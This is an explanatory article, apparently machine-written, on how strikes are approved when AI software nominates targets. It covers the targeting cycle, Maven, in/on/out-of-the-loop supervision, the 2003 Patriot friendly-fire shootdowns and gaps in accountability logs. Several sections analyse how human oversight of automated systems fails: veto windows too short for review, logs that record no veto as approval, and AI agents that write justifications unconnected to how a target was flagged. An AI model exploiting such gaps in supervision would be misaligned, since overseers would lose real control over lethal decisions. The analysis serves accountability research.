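# Human authorisation and accountability records in AI-enabled targeting systems

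## How a strike is approved and where AI enters

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) software to find possible targets, nominate them for attack and rank them, and some weapons can select and strike a target on their own. Where the software only advises, a person still has to approve the attack. Human authorisation is the decision to permit an attack, made by someone with the power to order it. The accountability record is the evidence of that decision left in logs, orders, messages and target files.

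An investigator examining a strike, such as the one on an Iranian school described in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), first asks who approved it and what that person knew. Both questions are hard to answer because, by the time a commander approves an attack, analysts, targeting officers, lawyers and planners have each handled the target and passed on part of what they knew. Software now does some of this work.

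### The targeting cycle

The targeting cycle runs from finding a possible target, through checking and approval, to the strike and the assessment of its effects. *Joint Publication 3-60* (US Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2018) divides it into six phases, from the commander's objectives to combat assessment, and staffs may run these partly in parallel. NATO's *AJP-3.9* covers the same process, but the United States defines a target more narrowly than NATO does and reserves the right to follow its own doctrine in coalition operations. Anyone investigating a coalition strike therefore has to establish whose doctrine the staff were following.

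A target usually enters the cycle when a sensor, such as a drone's camera, a satellite or a radio receiver, detects something. An intelligence analyst then has to identify it from its appearance, electronic emissions or other observed characteristics. In planned operations the analyst often starts instead with an enemy system, such as an air defence network, and works down through its components to one building or vehicle. The observation behind a planned strike may therefore be old by the day of the attack.

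If the analyst or a targeting officer thinks a potential target is worth attacking, they nominate it. Staff open an electronic target folder, which holds intelligence, operational, planning and legal information on the target. This folder is the closest thing the ordinary process has to a case file. As it fills, staff move the target from a list of candidates to the joint target list, or to a restricted list if there are conditions on striking it, such as a ban on using cluster munitions. A separate no-strike list holds hospitals, schools, religious sites and other protected places.

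The next step, vetting, is optional. The commander may ask intelligence agencies to check that the target is what its nominators think it is. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise reserving vetting for targets that analysts could easily mischaracterise or that civilians may share with the military, because vetting every target would overwhelm the agencies. The commander is not bound by the agencies' doubts. The Joint Chiefs write that vetting serves to clarify the risk, "not to reduce or share in the risk of a strike". A board or similar body then validates candidate targets by checking them against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders that limit when and how troops may use force).

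Trained staff also estimate the likely harm to civilians and civilian property. This harm depends on the weapon, so before anyone approves the strike, planners pair the target with candidate weapons and prepare an estimate for each type. Under US doctrine, no commander may base the decision on a casualty estimate alone, and when the expected harm exceeds a set threshold, the decision goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

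A military lawyer, called a judge advocate in the US, reviews the target against the law and the rules of engagement. The lawyer only advises; under the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, commanders and operators make the final decision. A lawyer's initials in a file therefore show that someone gave advice, but not what the commander thought of it.

A commander with engagement authority, the power to order or permit an attack, approves strikes. For planned strikes, the joint force commander, who leads the forces of all the services in an operation, receives a draft list of prioritised targets and may approve, reject or change it, or delegate the task. Practice has varied. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, recalled in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* that early in the war in Afghanistan the four-star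 general in charge of US Central Command had to approve every bomb. At the other extreme, one decision covers a whole list of targets. Staff normally brief the joint force commander on a summary of the plan, so the commander may approve a strike after seeing much less than the target folder contains.

Whoever approves a strike must apply three rules of the law of armed conflict. The rule of distinction permits attacks only against combatants, military objectives, and civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting. The rule of proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The customary rule of precautions in attack, as Brian Hudson summarises it in an opinion piece for Foreign Policy In Focus, requires forces to take all feasible steps to verify the target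 and reduce harm to civilians, and to call off an attack once it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the attack would be unlawful.

"Expected", "anticipated" and "feasible" refer to the moment of decision. A strike's lawfulness can therefore depend on what the approver reasonably believed at the time, and whether it killed civilians does not settle the question. An investigator who has only the approver's name has little evidence for judging whether the strike was lawful.

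After approval, planners finish assigning aircraft, munitions and supporting forces, and issue the tasking order. In an air campaign, the air component commander then passes engagement authority for the planned missions to the crews who fly them. The weapon operator who releases the bomb therefore holds some authority, but must still follow the rules of engagement. After the strike, analysts assess the damage, including damage to civilians and their property, and recommend whether to strike again.

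### Targets that appear suddenly

Most US planning cycles last about 72 to 96 hours, but planners told Deptula in 2015, during operations against the Islamic State group in Syria, that getting a single target approved could take more than 45 days. When a target turns up too late for the day's tasking order, staff use dynamic targeting, which does the same work in six steps (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess), sometimes within minutes. "Fix" means confirming the target's identity and location. The legal and civilian-harm checks and the approval itself take place in the "target" step. A moving missile launcher is the obvious candidate for dynamic targeting, but planners can also schedule attacks on mobile targets, and a stationary target can become urgent.

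The roles also change. In an air operations centre, the headquarters that runs an air campaign, the combat operations division validates the target, checks it against the no-strike list, estimates the collateral damage and works out the options. It does as much of this as possible in parallel. An air component commander who holds authority over time-sensitive targets may delegate it to the director of the centre or the chief of that division. The crew may then need clearance from a controller on the ground or in a surveillance aircraft. When an armed drone detects the target itself, finding and fixing can happen almost at the same time, and the approval that follows may be much shorter.

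The U.S. Air Force concedes that, in their haste, planners give less thought to matters such as fuse settings and the direction of attack, which can raise the risk of harming civilians or friendly troops. The general standard of diligence stays the same, but staff may know less about the target before they strike it. So a senior commander with a list and a briefing is likely to approve a planned strike, while an officer on shift with a few minutes to decide may approve a dynamic one.

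### What the software does

AI can now do part of the work at nearly every step before approval. The Maven Smart System, which the US company Palantir supplies to the Pentagon, combines AI tools for several of these steps in one product. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to automate the detection step of the cycle. The project's algorithms detected, tagged and tracked objects and people in surveillance footage, so that analysts would not have to stare at a screen for sixteen hours a day.

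Maven now also fuses many data feeds on a shared map. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated this publicly in March 2026 and said that decision-makers had previously watched eight or nine separate systems, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). In September, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reported the AI chief's count as "six, eight, ten". The shared map is convenient, but the approver sees a picture that software has assembled, and an investigator has to find out which sources went into it and how old they were.

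Stanley then demonstrated how an object on the map becomes a target. A user clicks on the object to make it a detection, which moves into a workflow. The system generates possible courses of action, and officials use it to work out which aircraft or other asset would best carry out the strike. They select an option and move straight to executing it. One interface combines nomination, ranking and the choice of weapon, which doctrine spreads over several staffs and phases. A former senior defence official complained to DefenseScoop that people had watched the demonstration and concluded that AI was running the war in the Middle East. The official said it wasn't, though the conclusion was easy to reach.

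Palantir has also built tools for estimating civilian harm. Its engineers showed Air & Space Forces Magazine a check that searches for schools, hospitals and housing within a radius of a proposed target. The customer sets the radius and picks the data, which always include the no-strike list. Because that list can be out of date, the engineers see potential in adding phone locations, social media posts and reports from aid workers, which an AI tool can scan for signs of civilians. A targeting officer then confirms or rejects each finding. This could well save lives, but the commander can conclude from a clean result only that the check found nothing within the chosen radius and data.

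Language models, which produce text, can also summarise intelligence reports and draft a strike package, the bundle of target data, weapon choice and plan that goes to the commander. Public evidence of their use in targeting is thin. Hudson, in the Foreign Policy In Focus piece, wrote that US forces used Anthropic's model Claude alongside Maven in the 2026 campaign against Iran to process classified intelligence, suggest coordinates and rank targets. Hudson added that this was not evidence that AI had chosen every target independently, and that Palantir, according to Reuters, later faced the task of removing Anthropic's technology from Maven. Even drafting can affect the commander's decision, because a busy commander may read only the summary and would then have no way to notice that the model had left out a fact.

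Maven is a command-and-control platform that analyses battlefield data and identifies targets, according to a Reuters report in The Business Standard, *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*. It is well past the experimental stage. In a memo of 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg designated it a programme of record, which gives it a dedicated line in the defence budget, and set the end of September as the deadline for the transition, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). Eight days before the deadline, Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, wrote that Feinberg had ordered the transition but did not say that it was complete. The memo also moves oversight of Maven from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to Stanley's office,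 which the Pentagon renamed the Super Intelligence Office in November, as Newsroom America reported.

Use of Maven has grown faster than the paperwork. Every US combatant command already had the system by March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). At the conference that Harper covered, a Pentagon official said the number of users had grown from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September, and Stanley credited the system with helping US forces to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. Vincent (2026) reported in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* that a further expansion of licences, across the Marine Corps, took effect on 1 October.

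### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Pentagon officials describe Maven as a decision-support system, meaning software that informs or recommends targeting decisions but does not itself release a weapon. An autonomous weapon system, by contrast, can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated.

The Harpy, a drone with a warhead made by Israel Aerospace Industries, is a long-standing example. A crew launches it towards an area where they expect enemy radars. It circles there, and when it detects a radar emission of a type stored in its memory, it dives on the source. The crew decides where and when to send it and what types of emitter it should attack. Nobody nominates the particular radar it hits or checks what is near that radar at the time. Whoever approves the launch has to apply distinction, proportionality and precautions in advance to any emitter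 the weapon might detect.

A commander working from Maven can apply the same rules with a particular target in view. That difference is large, but it concerns only the last step. The definition of decision support depends on who releases the weapon, so it covers both a program that displays a map and one that has found the target, ranked it, proposed the bomb and written the summary. The boundary may also move. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that Maven, as a programme of record, could in theory go from proposing targets for human review to being the platform forces use for the targeting itself, a change the official called "a big deal".

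## Three kinds of human supervision: in, on and out of the loop

Writers on military AI usually describe a person as in, on or out of the loop, depending on how much control that person has over a weapon. The loop is the sequence of finding a target, deciding to attack it and firing. *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, used these terms in arguing for a ban on weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. It defines an in-the-loop weapon as one that can select targets and deliver force only with a human command. An on-the-loop weapon can do so under the oversight of an operator who can override it, and an out-of-the-loop weapon can do so without any human input or interaction.

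These terms were in use before Human Rights Watch adopted them. It quoted a US Air Force document in which the Air Force expected people to move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", where they would monitor "the execution of certain decisions". The distinction also appears in older research on supervisory control, the job of watching over an automated process and intervening when it goes wrong. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, equates manual control with being in the loop and supervision with being on it, and treats them as different jobs. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had summarised the research on people and automation in an unpublished 1992 paper. A supervisor has to stay alert for hours while nothing happens, and still understand the situation well enough to intervene at short notice. After more than 35 years around air defence systems, Hawley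 concluded that reliable supervision of a complex automated system is in many respects "an unreasonable performance expectation".

Human Rights Watch had a similar worry, so it counted an on-the-loop weapon as fully autonomous if the supervision was so limited that the weapon was effectively out of the loop. The difference between on and out of the loop is therefore a matter of degree and depends largely on how much time the supervisor has to intervene.

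### The classes in US policy

The US military has its own vocabulary. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, never mentions a loop. It defines these classes instead:

- A semi-autonomous weapon system, once activated, "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.
- An autonomous weapon system, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".
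- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous one whose design lets operators intervene and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

The original 2012 directive used the term "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new version drops "human", but that version also defines an operator as a person, so the change makes little difference.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) adds loop terms that the directive does not use, equating semi-autonomous weapons with "in the loop", supervised ones with "on the loop" and autonomous ones with "out of the loop". Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) had matched them in much the same way, but noted that the directive's "autonomous" class also includes supervised weapons. So if an official says that a weapon was autonomous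 in the directive's sense, an investigator cannot tell from this alone whether a person could have stopped it.

The directive's definition also depends on who selected the target, whereas "in the loop" suggests that someone gave the order to fire. The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon must decide which targets to engage, but the software may find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones and choose when to fire. Under the directive, one decision can cover a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a type of target, such as a model of tank. An operator who selects a formation may therefore have approved attacks on tanks without looking at each one.

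The definitions also differ in that a weapon is autonomous if it *can* select and engage targets, but semi-autonomous if its makers or users *intend* it to engage only selected ones, so the same hardware may meet both definitions. South Korea's army began testing the SGR-1 sentry gun along the border with North Korea in 2010. According to Human Rights Watch, the gun could not fire without a human command, but an engineering journal reported that it also had an automatic mode. If a weapon has more than one mode, its name is not enough to classify an engagement, and the log has to include the mode it was in when it fired.

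Neither scheme requires a person to approve every attack. In 2013 Human Rights Watch credited the original directive with recognising a basic requirement for a human "in the loop" in decisions to use lethal force, but noted that senior officials could waive the restrictions. The current policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which means broad human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not manual control. Senior officials must approve most kinds of autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, but supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vessels against incoming missiles are exempt from that review. President Trump has ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by early September 2026, according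 to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

### What the software does if nobody acts

For anyone who has to read a log, it helps to define the categories by what the software does when the person does nothing.

| Category | If the person does nothing | Closest class in the directive | What the log shows about the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | The system holds fire | Semi-autonomous | An approval |
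| On the loop | The system fires when the veto window closes | Operator-supervised autonomous | No veto |
| Out of the loop | The system fires, and has no channel for approving or stopping it | Autonomous, without supervision | Only an activation, with its parameters |

An approval is an event, so software can record its time, the user account and the target. A missing veto is harder to interpret. The supervisor may have examined the target and agreed with the system, been looking at another target, or left the console. They may also have pressed the veto button after the connection failed. If the system records only vetoes, the log is the same in all these cases. An investigator can ask the supervisor afterwards, but the answer is testimony from someone with an interest in remembering that they examined the target carefully.

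With an out-of-the-loop weapon, the record of human decisions ends at activation. It can show who activated the weapon, in what area, for how long and against what types of target. The record is more useful if these parameters gave that person a fair idea of what the weapon might hit, as they would for a ten-minute search of an empty stretch of sea but not for a six-hour search over a town.

The defaults also determine what happens when communications fail. If the link is lost, an in-the-loop weapon holds fire, while an on-the-loop weapon keeps firing and so moves out of the loop without anyone changing a setting. The 2012 version of the Department of Defense's directive addressed part of this problem. It required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that, after losing communications, they would not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already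 selected. The 2023 version has no equivalent sentence. It does require any weapon to break off or request further input if it cannot complete an engagement as its commander and operator intended, but requesting input is impossible without a working link.

### A drone, a ship's gun and a loitering munition

Remotely piloted aircraft are easy to classify. The drones that Human Rights Watch described in 2012 relied on a person to make the final decision to fire, so they are human-in-the-loop systems and belong to the directive's semi-autonomous class. A missile that steers itself to the chosen target after launch does not change the classification, because the operator has already selected the target. The log should contain a release command from the crew, which shows that someone fired the weapon. However, the crew may have been acting on a distant commander's approval, which an investigator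 has to find separately.

A ship's close-in gun is harder to classify. The US Navy first installed the Phalanx, which fires 3,000 to 4,500 rounds a minute, in 1980 to shoot down anti-ship missiles at short range. The Navy describes it as able to search, detect, evaluate, track, engage and assess the kill autonomously. Human Rights Watch writes that human involvement in such defences generally, where there is any, consists of "accepting or overriding the computer's plan of action" within seconds. That description covers two kinds of supervision, because a person is in the loop if the gun cannot fire until they accept the plan, but on the loop if it fires unless they override it.

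Published descriptions often don't make clear which of these applies. A US Army publication said that a human operator certifies the target for C-RAM, the land version of the Phalanx that protects bases against rockets and mortar shells. That would put the operator in the loop. Peter W. Singer, an expert on robotic warfare whom Human Rights Watch quotes, wrote that the operator has only a veto, and half a second to use it. Germany's Mantis system can open fire within 4.5 seconds of detecting a target about three kilometres away, and its operator "only has to monitor" the process. Human Rights Watch could not establish whether monitoring included the power to stop it. If it did not, the operator could only watch, and an operator with half a second to use a veto can do little more.

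A loitering munition, which circles over an area until it finds something to attack, can fall into any of the three categories. If it sends back pictures and waits for an operator to choose a target, the operator is in the loop. If it signals that it has found a target and attacks unless the operator stops it, the operator is on the loop. The Harpy's crew is out of the loop after launch if they have no way to call it off. The Harpy is also autonomous under the directive, because a type of radar is not a specific target group. The most useful record for such a munition is the one made at launch, because the explosion may destroy any data stored on board.

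The directive classes some homing missiles as semi-autonomous even though they find their target only after launch. The crew must follow procedures that maximise the chance that only targets the operator selected are in the seeker's view when it switches on. A homing missile and a loitering munition may carry similar sensors and software but belong to different classes because the loitering munition searches a larger space for longer. To check the classification afterwards, an investigator would need to know where the crew thought the target was and where the seeker began searching.

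### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot air defence system is a hard test of on-the-loop supervision because people died while trained crews were supervising it. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only after an operator authorises the engagement, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts the engagement. The operator can also abort the missile in flight.

Hawley traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, shooting at the wrong object was an acceptable risk. Patriot worked at lower altitudes, in crowded airspace where misidentification was much more likely, and the Army told crews not to use the automatic mode when it first fielded the system in 1984. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too fast for a person to approve each engagement,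 so crews switched to automatic. After the war, the Army came to rely on that mode and also cut its crews' training and experience.

On 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) says the Patriot battery mistook the aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The classification criteria in Patriot's computer were broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the descending Tornado met them. The aircraft's identification transponder, which should have marked it as friendly, did not respond, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification mode that all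 coalition aircraft used.

The crew had about one minute to decide. Much of their communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so they could not see the wider airspace. The inquiry found that the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

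Public accounts leave some doubt about whether the crew was in or on the loop in this engagement. The Ministry of Defence writes that the crew "launched the missile", which suggests a positive command. Hawley attributes both of that year's shootdowns to the Army's reliance on the automatic mode, in which a missile launches unless someone stops it. The word "autonomous" adds to the confusion. FlightGlobal reported that missing equipment had restricted the battery to "autonomous mode", but in the Ministry's account the battery was autonomous in the sense that it was poorly connected to its headquarters. An Army briefing covered in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) recommended both running Patriot manually and avoiding "autonomous fire units", which are probably separate pieces of advice. Families and courts may treat a crew's mistaken decision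 to fire differently from its failure to stop a mistaken automatic launch.

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. It could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. According to Hawley, this arrangement led to the second shootdown. Electromagnetic interference between radars produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. The first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. Its missile searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist, found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it. The U.S. Army later confirmed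 that the two shootdowns killed three people.

In this case a person gave an order that caused the launch, but nobody had decided to attack anything. An accurate log of the order could still mislead a reader who did not know the mode of each battery. An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director for not terminating the engagement after launch, because it thought there was enough evidence at the time to do so. Hawley thought the reprimand unwarranted and attributed the board's view to hindsight. Hawley also doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that they had hit an aircraft. On-the-loop supervision tends to assign blame as the board did, by holding a person responsible for not stopping the machine.

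Patriot's record against missiles complicates the case against its automatic mode. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight successes and one probable success. None of the missiles caused damage. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, so the two shootdowns amount to roughly one in 20,000 sorties, which would be a respectable error rate for many machines. But they were also two of Patriot's eleven engagements, because even rare mistakes make up a large share of engagements when nearly everything in the sky is friendly.

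The board concluded that Patriot's "largely automatic" way of operating suited heavy missile attacks but not this war, and it recommended more oversight and control by operators. It also conceded that it often had too little data to establish the exact causes of the shootdowns. The Air Force had already gone further. After the F/A-18 was shot down, it withdrew the Patriot units' authority to engage, even in self-defence, so that they could fire only with specific approval from Air Force controllers. This put a person back in the loop, but Hawley points out that it also removed Patriot from the fight, since ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to obtain approval.

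### Twelve tracks and ten seconds

In each Patriot case, the crew had to judge a single false track. With many tracks, supervision can fail even if the supervisor has perfect information and makes no mistakes.

Suppose that a ship's defence system detects 12 incoming tracks at the same moment and marks them all as hostile. It sends one supervisor a notice for each track and allows 10 seconds to veto any of the engagements. Checking a track properly takes 6 seconds, so the supervisor agrees that the first track is hostile but is still checking the second when the time runs out. The system engages all 12 tracks. Its log shows 12 notices, 12 engagements and no vetoes, although the supervisor completed only one review.

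The number of reviews one supervisor can complete is the window divided by the time per review, rounded down. Here, a 10-second window with 6 seconds per review allows one review. To review all 12 tracks, the ship would need either 12 supervisors or a 72-second window, by which time the missiles would probably have hit it. If the tracks appeared 6 seconds apart instead of all at once, one supervisor could review them all. If they appeared 3 seconds apart, the supervisor could review at most seven, and only by choosing well which ones to skip.

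A log that also recorded when the supervisor opened and closed each track would show one review and eleven engagements without a review. Even a completed review may not reflect independent judgement, because people tend to defer to the machine.

The supervisor can also stop all the engagements with a single command to hold fire. This takes perhaps a second and needs no review, and the Patriot commanders tried something close to it when they put the launchers on standby. But if the tracks are real missiles, holding fire may lose the ship. Few supervisors would take that risk because of a vague doubt, so a log with no command to hold fire is weak evidence that the supervisor was satisfied with all 12 engagements.

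With a person in the loop, the same 10 seconds would produce at most one reviewed approval. The log would show that approval and 11 expired requests, and the system would have held fire on those 11 tracks. Holding fire would be disastrous if they were missiles, but it would be the right outcome if they were friendly aircraft. Navies accept the on-the-loop default for close defence because something skimming the sea towards a ship is unlikely to be anything but a missile. Over Kuwait and Iraq in 2003, a track was more likely to be a friendly aircraft than a missile.

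Directive 3000.09 does not specify how many tracks one person may supervise. In 2013 Human Rights Watch asked whether a single operator managing a dozen on-the-loop weapons could meet the directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". A 2018 US government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, calls "appropriate" a flexible term because no fixed level of human judgment suits every context.

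## Where the three categories fail to describe targeting software

The three categories suit the ship's defence system with its twelve tracks because one machine makes one kind of decision, whether to fire, and at one moment a person either can or cannot affect it. The terms in, on and out of the loop depend on this arrangement, but software that helps to choose targets rarely has it. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, object that labels such as "human-in-the-loop" "fail to reflect how systems behave in practice".

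A hypothetical strike shows most of the difficulties. An air force is looking for hidden weapons stores in a district of 10,000 buildings. Software searches satellite and drone images of the whole district and nominates buildings for attack. A language model summarises the intelligence on each one. A commander approves or rejects the nominations, and a pilot bombs the approved buildings, one of which is a warehouse. This strike is correctly described as having a person in the loop, since no bomb falls until the commander approves and the pilot acts, but that description leaves out most of what led to the bombing.

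### Decisions made before the commander sees a target

A commander who approves targets nominated by software is in the loop for the approval but has no part in the nomination. If the software nominates 145 of 10,000 buildings, the commander can look at those 145, but nobody looks at the rest. The commander can reject a nominated warehouse but has no practical way to compare it with the buildings the software did not nominate.

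Armed forces already use software to nominate targets. Bo, a researcher in international law, cites Israel's Gospel and Lavender systems in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) as decision aids that help to produce, identify and even nominate targets. Bo also draws on a paper for the campaign group Article 36, in which Anna Turek and Richard Moyes observed that such software and autonomous weapons work in a similar way until force is used, because both match sensor data against stored profiles of targets.

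People make some of the important decisions long before any engagement. The software in the example scores each building and nominates those above a threshold that someone chose. Suppose that 50 of the 10,000 buildings really hold weapons.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons stores nominated, out of 50 | 45 | 35 |
| Other buildings nominated, out of 9,950 | About 100 (1%) | About 10 (0.1%) |
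| Share of nominations that are mistakes | 69% | 22% |

With the low threshold, more than two-thirds of the 145 nominations are mistakes, and the commander has to catch them. Raising the threshold cuts the nominations to 45, fewer than a quarter of them mistakes, but the air force then misses 15 weapons stores instead of 5. Neither setting is obviously right. Choosing between them means weighing the danger to civilians against the danger to the air force's own side, which seems like a decision for a commander. But an engineer may have made it months earlier while trying to improve a test score, and the strike log shows a person in the loop in either case.

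Training data causes similar problems. Bo points out that programmers set the basic parameters of such systems, while other people supply the data and still others label it in small, repetitive tasks. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a targeting model that was trained on forest scenes and misidentifies vehicles in a desert. This can happen without anyone deciding to use an unsuitable model, because a unit may move and take its software along.

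If the commander has time to review only 40 of the 145 nominations, the list's default order determines which 40. Ranking by military value would put different buildings in front of the commander than ranking by the software's confidence, but the person who chose the default may never have thought of it as a targeting decision.

### Software that writes the reasons

Language models can also work as agents, which carry out several steps in a row and use other software. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) reports that the US company Scale AI has described "agentic warfare", in which AI systems would "plan, test, and execute, multi-step actions". Tan finds it unclear where this kind of AI would fall in the Pentagon's definitions. Simmons-Edler and colleagues already list the company's Defense Llama as a system demonstrated for command, targeting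 and report synthesis.

Suppose that image software flags a warehouse because of its roof and the tyre tracks outside. An AI agent then gathers other facts to support the nomination and drafts both the recommendation to bomb the building and the justification for it. It writes that trucks visited at night, that an intercepted call mentioned the street and that the owner has a cousin in an armed group. All of this may be true, but the commander reads an argument that no analyst made and that does not explain why the software flagged the building.

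When one officer nominates a target and another checks it, their agreement is some evidence that the nomination was sound. If one AI agent wrote both the recommendation and the justification, their agreement is very weak evidence, but the file may not show that the same agent wrote both. An investigator can ask an analyst what they left out and why, but an agent asked the same question will produce new text that may have little to do with how it wrote the original. The investigator therefore needs the reports the agent had access to and the drafts it produced.

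### Software without a weapon

None of this software releases a bomb, so categories that describe weapons do not apply to it. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, former Pentagon advisers Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn write that decision-support systems "are not weapon systems." The Pentagon's senior review of autonomous weapons would therefore not cover the program that nominated the warehouse.

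The US Marine Corps selected Bullfrog in July 2026. It detects and tracks drones and automatically aims firearms at them, according to JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026). Officials have to assign Bullfrog to a category because it is a weapon, but they do not have to categorise the nomination software, although a mistake there could easily kill more people. According to the introduction to ChinaTalk's interview with Horowitz, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, the real risks come less from killer drones than from generals who trust their dashboards too much.

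A UN group of government experts may have moved this boundary, perhaps unintentionally, in a report on lethal autonomous weapons adopted on 4 September 2026. The report describes such a system as a combination of weapons and other technology "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a person operating it. Aurel Sari, who analysed the wording in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), thinks it could cover parts of a targeting network that are not weapons.

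Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated". A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have qualified, because the battery can fire without it. The newer phrase, "operating together", is looser. In a network, one sensor's data may pass through an analysis program to whichever weapon is available, and the combination may change for the next target. The group's Chair said the two phrases had the same meaning, but Sari doubts it. If Sari is right, states might have to put analysis software through the legal review that international law requires for new weapons.

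The word "capable" also matters. According to a United Nations transcript, the Chair recorded before the adoption that the description depends on what a system can do, not on the purpose of its design. If the warehouse software could send targets straight to an armed drone once someone switched off the approval step, a lawyer could argue that the software and drone together are capable of engaging without a person, even though a commander and a pilot intervened in this case.

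### Approvals that outlast the situation

The categories also fit only when a person's approval applies to a particular engagement, but one approval may cover a list, an area or a period. Tan imagines a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation of enemy tanks that aerial reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the swarm may search for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. Tan thinks such a search would arguably break the chain of human judgment, and that it is uncertain whether the commander who approved the attack would be responsible if the swarm's actions were then unlawful.

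In CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), UN experts provisionally agreed that a weapon can still count as autonomous when an operator sets the parameters of its targets. In September 2026 their Chair distinguished between a formation that military personnel have identified and a class of targets from which the system selects. This distinction is useful at launch, when the swarm has a formation to attack, but less so once the tanks scatter. A tank behind a barn may belong to the formation or to another unit, and the software alone determines which.

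A single weapon can also change category during one flight. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that a loitering munition may switch between a mode in which a person authorises the attack and one in which AI carries it out. Jamming gives armed forces a strong reason to want this. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, says that most drones depend on a continuous link to an operator and become scrap or drift off course if jamming cuts it. It adds that automatic target recognition is already routine in Ukraine. A former Pentagon official likewise argues in War on the Rocks that electronic warfare has made AI-enabled weapons necessary.

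Suppose an operator selects a truck on a drone's video feed, jamming cuts the link a kilometre before impact, and the drone's software keeps tracking the truck. As long as the truck stays in view, the operator has selected the target, as with any guided missile. But if the truck drives under a bridge and two similar trucks come out, the software has to choose between them. The operator has then gone from in the loop to out of the loop, although the approval has not changed. *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), by the German parliament's research service, treats lost links and swarms as special cases for human control.

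An update could have the same effect. The supplier might change the software so that, when it loses a truck, it picks the closest match instead of stopping, and the crew might never hear about it. Decision-support software could also change category, as Bo notes that forces could modify it so that it no longer waits for a person.

### The case for a line at release

Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote Directive 3000.09, has reasons for applying the categories only to weapons. In the Council on Foreign Relations article, Horowitz and Kahn distinguish between the decision to start a military operation, the targeting process during it, and the use of a particular weapon against a target. AI decision support belongs to the targeting process. People then decide whether to proceed and pass the targets to the operators of weapons that may have varying degrees of autonomy.

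Drawing the line at the release of a weapon has advantages. Release is a definite event, so there is less room to argue about whether a person ordered it. The line also makes it harder for a commander to claim that the software made the decision. If armed forces treated everything that influences a strike as a weapon, their reviewers would have to examine even weather forecasts.

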